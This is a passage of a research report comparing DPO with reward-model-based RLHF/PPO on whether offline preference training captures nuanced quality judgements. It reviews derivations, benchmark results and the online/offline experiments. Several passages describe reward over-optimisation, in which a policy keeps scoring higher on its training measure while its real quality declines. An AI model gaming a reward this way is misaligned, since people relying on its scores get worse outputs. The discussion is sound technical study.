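# Can offline preference optimisation without a reward model capture nuanced human judgements of quality?

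## How models are trained on preferences, with and without a reward model

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between answers. A person, or another model standing in for one, reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one, and developers use many thousands of these marks to adjust the model. Before this stage, developers pre-train the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and then fine-tune it on example answers so that it responds to instructions. Developers use comparisons where nobody has managed to write down what makes an answer good. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the stage as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify.

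Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way to use the comparisons, trains a separate model to score answers and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposed a method of the same name, DPO, which drops the scoring model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. DPO needs less computation and has fewer parts that can go wrong, and it spread quickly. But some people suspect that it teaches a model to avoid plainly bad answers while losing the finer distinctions people draw between good ones.

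### From preference pairs to a reward

Models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, with a label marking the one the rater preferred as the chosen response and the other as the rejected response. Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues, one of the datasets Rafailov and colleagues used, contains 170,000 conversations, each ending in such a pair.

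A preference label records which response a rater chose, but not why or how strongly they preferred it. A rater who finds one poem flat and the other alive gives the same label as a rater who catches a factual error. RLHF and DPO both train on these labels, so either method can learn finer distinctions only from patterns across many pairs.

Getting from marks to numbers takes an assumption about how choices relate to quality. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), a number for how good raters find it, and that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends on the difference between their rewards:

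$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(x, A) - r(x, B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a reward gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. A slight preference is therefore a small gap, which appears in the data as a nearly even split among raters.

This formula predicts choices using only the difference in reward between responses, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. DPO depends on this property.

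### The RLHF objective

RLHF first fits an explicit reward model, a separate model that judges responses. Developers usually build it by taking a language model and adding a layer that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the model to make the observed labels as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry, which means minimising this loss over the preference pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one:

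$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Next comes the language model itself. Researchers call it the policy and write it as π(y|x), the probability it gives to response y after prompt x. The aim is a policy whose responses earn a high reward without drifting too far from where the policy began:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

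Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the policy produces. The constant β controls how strongly the objective penalises this divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

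Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, so its scores become unreliable when the policy produces very different ones. Without the penalty, the policy may also collapse onto a single high-scoring answer, which is a problem for anyone who cares about originality.

Text consists of discrete tokens, so developers can't simply follow the gradient of the reward back through a sampled response. They use reinforcement learning instead, and early RLHF mostly relied on the Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, PPO adjusts the policy slightly towards higher scores, and the cycle repeats. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), this requires holding four models in memory at once, while DPO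 requires two.

### How DPO removes a step

DPO starts from the same objective and solves it on paper. Fix a single prompt, so that x can drop out of the notation. Write out the KL term, divide everything by −β, and the maximisation becomes a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right]$$

The reward term can move inside the logarithm, because r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β). That leaves π divided by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. This denominator is almost a probability distribution over responses. It fails only in that its values need not add up to one, and dividing by their sum repairs that:

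$$Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

With this normalising term in place, the quantity to minimise is a KL divergence between the policy and a particular distribution, minus log Z. The policy has no influence on log Z. A KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best possible policy is that distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)}{Z}$$

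The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. Rafailov and colleagues took this result from earlier work. It was hard to use directly because Z is a sum over every response the model could write.

Their own step was to read the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

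The impossible sum is still there. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it adds the same amount to the reward of every response, and Bradley–Terry ignores such amounts. Put the expression into the Bradley–Terry formula for a chosen and a rejected response, and the two copies of β log Z cancel. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Replace the unknown ideal policy with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, ask for the labels to be as probable as possible, and the DPO loss appears:

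$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}(y_c) - \hat{r}(y_r)\big), \qquad \hat{r}(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

This is the reward model's loss, except that DPO replaces the reward model's output with β times the log of the ratio between the response's probability under the model being trained and its probability under the reference model. That quantity, $\hat{r}$ in the formula, is the implicit reward.

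Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution loses no expressive power. If the reference model gives every response a probability above zero, then any reward function has an equivalent in this form that differs from it only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone. In principle, the implicit reward can therefore represent a preference for dry wit over sentiment as well as an explicit one can. The proof does not establish what training on a finite set of pairs will find, and *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) shows that the two methods can produce different results.

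### A small example

Suppose β is 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. Before training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so every response has an implicit reward of zero and DPO gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. Now suppose training doubles the probability of one chosen response and halves that of the rejected response in the same pair.

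The chosen response has an implicit reward of 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.069. The rejected response has an implicit reward of 0.1 × ln ½, or about −0.069. The logistic function converts the gap of 0.139 into a predicted probability of about 53.5% that the chosen response is preferred.

At β = 0.1, a fourfold change in the relative odds of two responses therefore indicates barely any preference. With β at 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues chose for summarisation, the same change gives a gap of 0.693 and a prediction of about 67%. To predict 75% at β = 0.1, the relative odds would have to shift by a factor of 3 to the tenth power, about 59,000. Because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, spreading this shift across two responses of 100 tokens each requires a change of only 5 to 6 per cent per token.

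The arithmetic shows that DPO has no minimum strength below which a preference is lost, because a faint preference is just a small shift in probabilities. The loss also weights each pair by how wrongly the implicit reward currently orders it. The weight is 0.5 at the start, about 0.465 after the shift above, and closer to 1 for a pair that the policy orders very wrongly.

However, the loss on a pair with one label keeps falling as the gap grows, so it has no minimum at 53.5%. Contrary labels on similar pairs can limit the gap, as can ending training early. The Bradley–Terry loss used to train an explicit reward model also lacks this minimum, so its absence alone can't distinguish the methods.

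### In what sense there is no reward model

DPO's derivation shows that it fits a reward to the preference pairs by the same statistical principle as RLHF, and stores that reward in the policy itself. People often describe DPO as training without a reward model, and *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* calls it "reward-free", but these descriptions are imprecise. The original paper's subtitle is *Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model*, and Lambert thinks readers often misunderstand this point.

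Anyone with a DPO-trained policy and its reference model can compute the implicit reward of a response that neither model has seen, and use it to rank answers. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, scores a DPO-trained model this way alongside conventional reward models. It omits β, a positive constant that does not affect the ranking. "Without a reward model" can therefore only mean without an explicit one, and the useful comparison is between implicit and explicit rewards.

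Of the many methods related to DPO, four come up often, and none uses an explicit reward model. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) softens the preference probability that the policy has to fit, to guard against overfitting the labels. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) averages the log-probabilities over a response's tokens instead of summing them and needs no reference model. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) also needs no reference model and, as *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) summarises it, combines the preference term with ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) replaces pairs with single responses labelled desirable or undesirable. In Lambert's view, the choice among such algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data.

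### The claim, and what counts as nuance

Xiao and colleagues recommend DPO when computing resources are limited and for well-defined tasks with "clear preference boundaries", but they call classic RLHF essential for open-ended tasks. They argue that an explicit reward model learns general preferences and smooths over noisy labels, while a DPO policy overfits the pairs it trains on. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) argues similarly and concludes that DPO is simpler but less robust.

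This explanation is plausible, but the evidence doesn't fully support the advice. Xiao and colleagues compare the two methods on optimisation complexity, training cost, reward modelling, generalisation to unfamiliar data, sampling strategy and the granularity of optimisation. None of these measures style, tone or originality. The claim that a method misses nuance because it overfits noisy labels is an inference and needs its own evidence.

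The question can be tested by training two copies of the same starting model, one with DPO on a set of preference pairs and the other against an explicit reward model fitted to the same pairs. The claim to test is that the DPO copy will agree less well with human preferences between competent responses because it lacks an explicit reward model. DPO could also do worse for some other reason, or explicit reward models could miss the same distinctions, in which case adding one would not help.

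"Agree with human preferences" also has two meanings, and a model may be good at one and poor at the other. It can mean that, given two responses written by somebody else, the reward ranks the one people preferred higher. The usual measure of this is ranking accuracy, the share of unseen preference pairs that a reward orders correctly. It can also mean that people prefer the responses the policy itself writes.

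Lambert gives a simple example of nuanced judgement. In February 2025 he asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. In one poem the fish grows an ocean in her heart, and the other plays on the old joke about a three-second memory. Neither contains a mistake, and a reader who prefers one is responding to voice, imagery or surprise. The choice between them has no right answer, unlike a question about who is president.

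A nuanced judgement is a preference between two competent responses that rests on qualities such as style, tone or originality rather than on a plain error. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed group and the research collective M-A-P, builds a dataset on roughly this definition. Twenty language models wrote responses to creative prompts in English and Chinese, and the researchers removed the roughly 15% that had serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest on a four-point scale, on which a 1 is correct but formulaic, a 2 is competent but predictable, and a 3 is creative enough to publish. A pair entered the dataset only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which response was better, the two responses' scores differed by at least a point, and a check found no confounding factors, such as a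 large difference in length.

That procedure helps to separate nuance from disagreement. Trained readers can share a preference even when it rests on something as hard to define as stylistic flair. Such a preference can also be strong. A reader may find a publishable story much better than a predictable one, even though the difference would not appear on any checklist of errors.

### Three differences in one comparison

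Most arguments about reward models rest on experiments that compare PPO with DPO, but switching between them changes at least three things at once.

**How the reward is computed.** *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) isolates the difference between explicit and implicit reward models. Both can be trained from the same base model, on the same pairs and with the same loss. The explicit model applies a single linear layer to the hidden representation of the prompt and response, a long list of numbers that the network computes as it processes the text, to get a score. The implicit model instead adds up, token by token, how much more probable the policy makes the response than the reference model does. If nuance is lost because there is no separate reward model, the cause must lie in this difference in how the reward is computed.

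**Where the responses come from.** Standard DPO is offline, meaning it trains on a fixed set of responses, which an earlier or different model may have written. PPO is online, so the policy writes new responses throughout training and learns from their scores. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) divides the whole field into online and offline methods. An offline policy may get no feedback on a habit it picks up during training, such as a pet phrase or a stock ending, because the fixed responses may not contain it.

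This difference tends to accompany the first because a new response has no human label, and an explicit reward model is the obvious way to score it immediately. But the mathematics does not require the two to go together. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that DPO does not rely on how the samples were generated. Developers can pause training periodically, collect new responses from the current policy, have a judge label them, and run DPO again. In this process, called iterative DPO, the judge may be a person, another language model or an explicit reward model.

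**Training prompts.** A reward model can score responses to prompts that no rater saw, so PPO can train on many more prompts than the preference pairs cover. In the summarisation experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, PPO used additional unlabelled Reddit posts and DPO did not. They suggest that a DPO policy could label responses to such prompts with its own implicit reward, but leave this for future work. When PPO outperforms DPO in a comparison of this kind, the extra prompts may explain part of the difference.

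The three can vary independently, as the common set-ups show:

| Set-up | What supplies the training signal | Responses | Prompts without human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Scores from an explicit reward model | Fresh, from the current policy | Usable |
| Standard DPO | Human labels | Fixed | Not used |
| DPO on pairs that a reward model labelled | Labels from an explicit reward model | Fixed | Usable |
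| Iterative DPO with human raters | New human labels each round | Fresh each round | Usable once raters label the responses |
| Iterative DPO with a reward model | Labels from an explicit reward model | Fresh each round | Usable |

An experiment that tests the effect of removing the reward model must keep the prompts and responses constant and change only how the reward is computed. Testing the effect of offline training requires keeping the loss and the source of the labels constant and changing only where the responses come from. An experiment that compares the first row with the second cannot isolate either effect.

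## The same preference data, trained both ways: DPO against PPO

Most claims about whether DPO or PPO works better go back to three sets of experiments from 2023 and 2024. DPO did better in the first, and PPO did better in the other two, by a wide margin on code and by almost nothing on following instructions. Because PPO also trains on new responses that the model generates during training, none of the three isolates how much performance is lost by having no explicit reward model. They could still put a rough limit on that loss if the measurements were sensitive enough to detect it.

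### Summaries and dialogue, 2023

Rafailov and colleagues began with a task where they knew the true reward. GPT-2-large, a small language model, had to turn the openings of film reviews into positive reviews. An existing sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the final scores. In a sweep of 22 training runs over several methods, DPO earned more reward than PPO for any given KL divergence from the reference model. It did so even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores, so the gap came from PPO's weaker optimisation and not from errors in a learned reward model. However, positivity is a much coarser quality than the nuanced judgements this report is about.

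The second task was summarising Reddit posts, using human preferences that an earlier team had collected. Both methods fine-tuned the same version of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 then compared each new summary with one that a person had written. With summaries sampled at temperature 0, where the model always takes its most probable next token, GPT-4 chose DPO's summary about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. PPO's summaries got much worse at higher temperatures, while DPO's were less affected. Both did worse against human summaries of news articles, which neither had trained on, but DPO still won 36% of its comparisons to PPO's 26%.

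The dialogue experiment did not test DPO against PPO, because Rafailov and colleagues had no working PPO model. They tried one that other developers had released, but could not find a setting in which it beat an untuned Pythia-2.8B, the base model for their own dialogue experiments. Instead, they compared DPO's answers with the best of 128 sampled answers to each question, as scored by an explicit reward model. GPT-4 rated DPO's answers as about equally helpful or better. This comparison is still useful for the question of nuance, because DPO matched answers chosen by an explicit reward model without using one itself.

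To check GPT-4's verdicts, the researchers recruited 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford computer science students and recent graduates, to compare summaries. Across 272 judgements, people preferred DPO's summary to PPO's 58% of the time. The margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way if those judgements were independent, but most pairs had two raters, so the real margin is somewhat wider. DPO probably led, but possibly by very little.

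The summaries in this check were hard to compare. Two people who read the same DPO and PPO summaries agreed on the better one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4 agreed with people 67% or 70% of the time, depending on its instructions. When one of the two summaries was much worse because PPO had produced it at a high temperature, all three rates rose to between 85% and 87%.

Which method won also depended on GPT-4's instructions. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked only which summary better covered the important points, and 54% of the time when asked to consider conciseness too. Rafailov and colleagues used the second wording for their main results because it matched the human raters better and the first led GPT-4 to favour longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. That choice was reasonable, but a stylistic preference for brevity over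 padding was enough to reverse the result.

### PPO with better tuning, 2024

The following year Xu, Fu and colleagues, in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked why PPO did badly in academic tests when companies had built ChatGPT and Claude with it. Part of their answer was that researchers had been running PPO poorly. They made three changes:

- **Advantage normalisation.** PPO adjusts the policy according to the advantage, which is how much better a response turned out than PPO had predicted. Rescaling these values within each batch keeps the size of the updates steady.
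- **Larger batches.** They raised the number of responses behind each round of updates from 64 to 512.
- **A moving reference model.** They let the reference model follow the policy slowly, so that the KL penalty didn't hold the policy too close to its starting point.

The table shows what each change added. The dialogue column gives the average score from an OpenAssistant reward model that was not used in training. The other two give the share of programming problems that the trained model solved within 5 attempts (APPS, introductory level) and within 1,000 (CodeContests).

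| Training | Dialogue score | APPS | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| PPO, small batches | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

On code, PPO only needed better tuning, which is what people often cite this study to prove. Untuned PPO left the model worse than it started. On dialogue, tuning hardly mattered, since PPO scored 0.706 before any of the three changes, compared with 0.611 for DPO. Adjusting β didn't close the gap with PPO, as DPO scored between 0.597 and 0.611 across the three values that Xu and colleagues tried.

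The size of PPO's lead over DPO on dialogue depends on the judge. All these models started from Llama 2 7B and trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (HH-RLHF). When GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the chosen responses in the dataset, PPO won 57% of the time and DPO 55%. When it compared the two methods directly, it preferred PPO in 42% of cases and DPO in 30%, with 28% ties. However, GPT-4 judged only 100 queries. It saw each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. PPO therefore won 42 of the 72 queries that had a winner, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

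Human raters, four to each pair, preferred PPO to DPO by 45% to 29%, with 26% ties. This agrees with GPT-4's judgement and is better evidence. Rafailov and colleagues' volunteers had the opposite preference, though on a different task, with a different base model and another implementation of PPO. PPO's lead shrank to 38% against 33% when compared with iterative DPO that used a reward model as the judge.

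The second dataset, SafeRLHF, comes closer to testing fine distinctions because its labels combine two goals. Xu and colleagues counted the more helpful answer as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. At first, only 55.4% of DPO's answers were safe. The starting model had been trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and its answers differed from those in the preference data. When the researchers fine-tuned it on SafeRLHF's own safe answers before applying DPO, the safety rate rose to 71.8%. PPO reached 99.5% from the original starting model and 99.6% from the fine-tuned one. Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's weakness to responses outside the preference data, which DPO can make more probable even though no rater approved them. They support this explanation with a small theoretical counterexample.

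They also tried removing the pairs in which both answers were unsafe. Helpfulness scores rose by 4.2 points for PPO and 4.1 for DPO. They suggest that PPO improved because the reward model could now "discern helpfulness at a more nuanced level", but DPO gained almost as much without an explicit reward model. The comparison is only approximate, because the baselines for the two methods started from differently tuned models, but it gives no sign that DPO failed to learn the finer distinctions in the cleaned data.

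The most lopsided result came from competitive programming. On CodeContests, a 34-billion-parameter model could test 1,000 candidate programs per problem and submit ten. The starting model solved 15.2% of the problems. After PPO training it solved 22.4%, and after iterative DPO it solved 3.2%. After standard DPO it solved none, and its output had turned into meaningless snippets of code.

Those figures show a serious weakness in DPO, but not one that bears on taste. PPO rewarded a program only if it passed every test case, and DPO's pairs likewise set correct programs against incorrect ones. Neither method used a learned reward model, so the gap can't show that such models capture something DPO misses. Passing a test is also very different from preferring one competent poem to another.

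### Five datasets and one starting model

The most careful of the three comparisons is *Unpacking DPO and PPO* by Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024). They started every run from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, and trained it separately on each of five preference datasets. For each dataset, both methods used the same pairs and prompts, so extra prompts can't explain any lead by PPO, though the new responses it generates during training could.

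They scored the results on 11 benchmarks, grouped into six categories. The table gives PPO's score minus DPO's, so a positive number favours PPO.

| Preference data | Source of the labels | Average of all six categories | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Coding | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Votes on a website | +0.6 | +0.7 | −2.0 | +4.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Volunteer users | +1.2 | −1.1 | −2.7 | +0.5 | +12.1 |
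| HH-RLHF | Human raters | +0.1 | +0.4 | −2.0 | +1.7 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | Language models | +0.3 | −1.0 | −8.0 | +6.6 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | +1.2 | +1.6 | +2.2 | +1.8 | −0.1 |
| Mean | | +0.7 | +0.1 | −2.5 | +2.9 | +2.3 |

PPO beat DPO on every dataset, and the overall difference of 0.7 points was statistically significant. The breakdown by category matters more here than the size of that difference. PPO's lead in safety comes almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where DPO had made the model much less safe, while its lead in coding is more consistent. Ivison and colleagues also found that PPO-trained models were far more likely to write out their reasoning before answering, which may explain PPO's 1.3-point lead in reasoning. PPO scored 2.5 points lower than DPO on truthfulness. The two methods were level on instruction following, the category closest to open-ended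 quality.

That last tie comes from two differences that nearly cancel out. The category averages three benchmarks. In AlpacaEval 1 and 2, a language model compares whole answers and picks the better one. In IFEval, a program checks whether the answer obeys a rule, such as a minimum of 400 words. PPO-trained models tended to do better on both versions of AlpacaEval, and led by an average of 3.4 points on the second. For the category to be tied, they must have scored at least three points lower on IFEval. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for the length of answers, so longer answers alone can't explain PPO's lead there. That lead supports the view that DPO misses something about quality more than any other result in the three studies.

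In a smaller repeat on a newer model, Llama 3 8B, Ivison and colleagues found that PPO again beat DPO, by 5.6 points on instruction following and by 0.8 on the overall average. The repeat covered only one model, with a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, the dataset on which PPO had done best before.

### Better reward models and better data

If an explicit reward model preserves nuance, a better one should preserve more of it. Ivison and colleagues tested this by training reward models with 13 or 70 billion parameters, either on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of six datasets about four times as large. They measured each model's ranking accuracy on RewardBench, then used it to train a policy with PPO.

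| Reward model | RewardBench | Mathematics (GSM8K) | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of all six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The extra data raised the small reward model's ranking score by almost 19 points, but the policy trained with that model got slightly worse. A reward model can therefore become much better at ranking other people's responses without making the policy write better. The larger UltraFeedback reward model helped mainly with school mathematics, and Ivison and colleagues conclude that better reward models make a marginal difference elsewhere.

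The bottom row is an exception to that conclusion. With a large reward model trained on varied data, the policy's AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 5.5 points over the first row, while its overall average fell slightly. A single run isn't conclusive, but this is the benchmark where one would expect a better sense of quality to appear. Standard DPO doesn't offer this option because it has no separate reward model to enlarge.

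The choice of data mattered much more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 with DPO on 14 datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback, and the average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, a spread of 9.5 points. The mean gap between DPO and PPO was 0.7. The worst results came from Chatbot Arena data, largely because of low safety scores.

The two versions of UltraFeedback allow a cleaner comparison. One based its labels on a single overall score for each response, and the other on the average of separate scores for several aspects, such as helpfulness. The averaged version raised the overall result by 0.7 points, as much as the mean gain from switching to PPO, and instruction following by 1.7. In both cases, DPO received only pairs with one response marked as the winner. Scoring the aspects separately changed some of those labels, and DPO learned from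 the difference. Some of the nuance that people find lacking in DPO-trained models may therefore have been lost when responses were given a single overall score, before training began.

Later research also finds that data matters a great deal, but studies differ on what makes it good. Ivison and colleagues found little difference between subsets of UltraFeedback whose responses came from strong, middling or weak models, and concluded that the preference labels matter more than the quality of the responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) instead finds that DPO's performance depends mainly on the quality of the chosen responses, and less on the rejected ones. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares five open datasets for DPO on two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It relies on general leaderboards and coding tasks, which can identify a strong dataset but don't show whether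 it taught the model anything about style.

### Later comparisons

The three main studies used models that are old and small by current standards, and a newer experiment suggests that their rankings of the methods may not hold for other models. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on school mathematics, using up to eight methods. At 1.5 billion parameters, an online method related to PPO solved 58.0% of the test problems, DPO solved 49.1%, and SimPO, a relative of DPO, came last of the offline methods with 38.7%. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first with 85.8%, just ahead of DPO. Li did not run the online methods at that size, so it is unknown whether they would still lead. In a separate test of 20 variants of DPO, none did significantly better than the original.

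This is a single-author preprint about one family of models. The scores depended partly on whether a model put its answer in the expected format. Mathematics also has right answers, so the rankings aren't direct evidence about taste. Still, if the order of methods can reverse between a small model and a medium one, a result on Llama 2 may not hold for current models.

A preliminary result on general preference data favours explicit reward models. In *DDO-RM*, Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used a reward model to score both responses in each pair, then moved the policy's probabilities towards the higher-scoring one. Their method ordered 56.0% of unseen UltraFeedback pairs correctly, compared with 52.4% for DPO. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the model had only 410 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues say that the comparison is unfair to DPO, which lacks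 the information in the reward model, and that the fair comparison would be with PPO using the same reward model. They had not yet run that experiment.

### What averages and model judges can detect

An average over benchmarks is a poor way to detect nuance. In Ivison and colleagues' suite, only the two versions of AlpacaEval compare whole answers by preference. Together they make up one ninth of the overall average, so a method could gain nine points on both and raise the average by only one. The rest covers areas such as factual knowledge, arithmetic, working code and refusals of harmful requests. Li found a similar effect, with the methods differing by 19.3 points on the kind of problem they had trained on, but by only 0.54 on harder mathematics and 0.47 on general reasoning. A 0.7-point difference between DPO and PPO is therefore compatible with a larger difference in prose quality, in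 either direction.

Win rates come closer to measuring nuanced judgements, but detecting a difference in them would take far more comparisons than these studies made. Suppose that tone or originality decides the preference on one prompt in ten, and that PPO wins 60% of those and half of the rest. Its overall win rate would be 51%. Distinguishing that from an even split, with a margin of error of one point, takes about 9,600 comparisons. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare responses to 100 queries. A study of that size can detect a broad difference in quality, but it would almost certainly miss a loss confined to the prompts where style matters most.

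Collecting more comparisons won't help if the judge's preferences are wrong. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked three doctoral students and six language models to choose between pairs of Chinese responses to 300 prompts. The students agreed with one another 77% to 80% of the time. The models agreed with one another 90% to 96% of the time, and in most cases they agreed less often with the students. Models evidently share some habits of judgement that people don't, so replacing GPT-4 with another model, or adding five more, is a weaker check than it appears.

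How researchers ask the question also matters. When Jin and colleagues had models grade responses one at a time, similar responses often got identical scores, so they switched to showing two side by side. They still asked about relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, and a witty answer could score the same as a dull one on all four.

Model judges can also prefer a wrong answer because of its style. In one example published by Rafailov and colleagues, the question was what 7 plus 2 is. The DPO model answered nine, then rambled about an invented method of arithmetic. The answer in the dataset was 11, and GPT-4 preferred it as direct and accurate. That was an early version of GPT-4, and newer models rarely fail at such sums. But if a judge can get 7 plus 2 wrong because one answer is crisper, it is a doubtful guide to which of two correct answers has the better voice.

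Human raters took part in two of the three studies, favouring DPO in one and PPO in the other. Rafailov and colleagues asked volunteers which summary better covered the most important points of a post, a question in which style counts for little. Neither research group published the raters' reasons, so each method's lead could have come from better writing or from fewer mistakes.

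## Fixed or fresh responses: separating offline training from the missing reward model

PPO's lead in the 2024 comparisons could come from its explicit reward model or from the new responses that the policy generates during training. Running the same loss on fixed responses and then on fresh ones helps separate these explanations. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison at Google DeepMind in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* and found a clear advantage for fresh responses. However, their online runs also used an explicit preference model, so measuring how much each ingredient contributes requires two other experiments, from Apple and Meta.

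### One loss, run offline and online

Tang and colleagues used IPO, the relative of DPO that guards against overfitting. It compares the same two implicit rewards as DPO, but with a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\hat{r}(y_c) - \hat{r}(y_r) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

The IPO loss, unlike the DPO loss, is lowest at a gap of one half and rises beyond it. Both methods can train on an old dataset or on pairs the policy has just generated.

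The experiment followed the design of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), in which a model stands in for the human raters. Tang and colleagues trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters on human labels, used it to relabel the training pairs, and treated its judgements as the truth. In the main experiments, every other model had 770 million parameters. They trained the offline policies directly on the golden labels. For the online runs, they first trained a smaller preference model, the proxy, on those same labels. The policy then wrote two responses to each prompt, and the proxy chose between them.

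The golden model scored a policy by comparing the policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed baseline. The experiment therefore could not detect any subtlety that the golden model had failed to learn from human raters.

The researchers repeated this on four datasets, covering Reddit summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and Chatbot Arena conversations. They plotted each policy's win rate against its KL divergence from the starting model. With both kinds of training, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from that model. This is over-optimisation, in which a policy keeps improving on the measure it trains on while its real quality declines.

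Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation with explicit reward models. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024) also found it in DPO, IPO and a third offline method, so removing the explicit reward model does not prevent it. With a weak KL constraint, their policies often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

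At the same KL divergence, Tang and colleagues' online policies generally beat the offline ones, and the best online results were higher on all four datasets. The gap was larger for summaries and helpful dialogue than for the other two. Poor tuning of the offline runs probably does not explain the gap, because the researchers tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths offline but only one configuration online. However, earlier work had already tuned that online configuration extensively for summarisation.

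### Five possible explanations

Online training might work better because the policy learns from a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences. Training on the shuffled pairs worked little better than training on the original dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came much closer to online training. Slight shuffling did not hurt performance. The timing of the responses seems to matter more than their variety, and the policy seems to learn most from responses similar to those it is currently writing.

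**Data quality.** To test whether the fixed responses were just not good enough, the researchers had fully trained online policies write both responses in each pair, and the golden model labelled them. A policy trained offline on these much better responses barely improved. It did better when one of the two responses came from the starting model, even though those responses were weaker. This seems to conflict with *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, which found the quality of the chosen responses to be the main factor. Good responses may help only if they aren't too far from what the model already writes.

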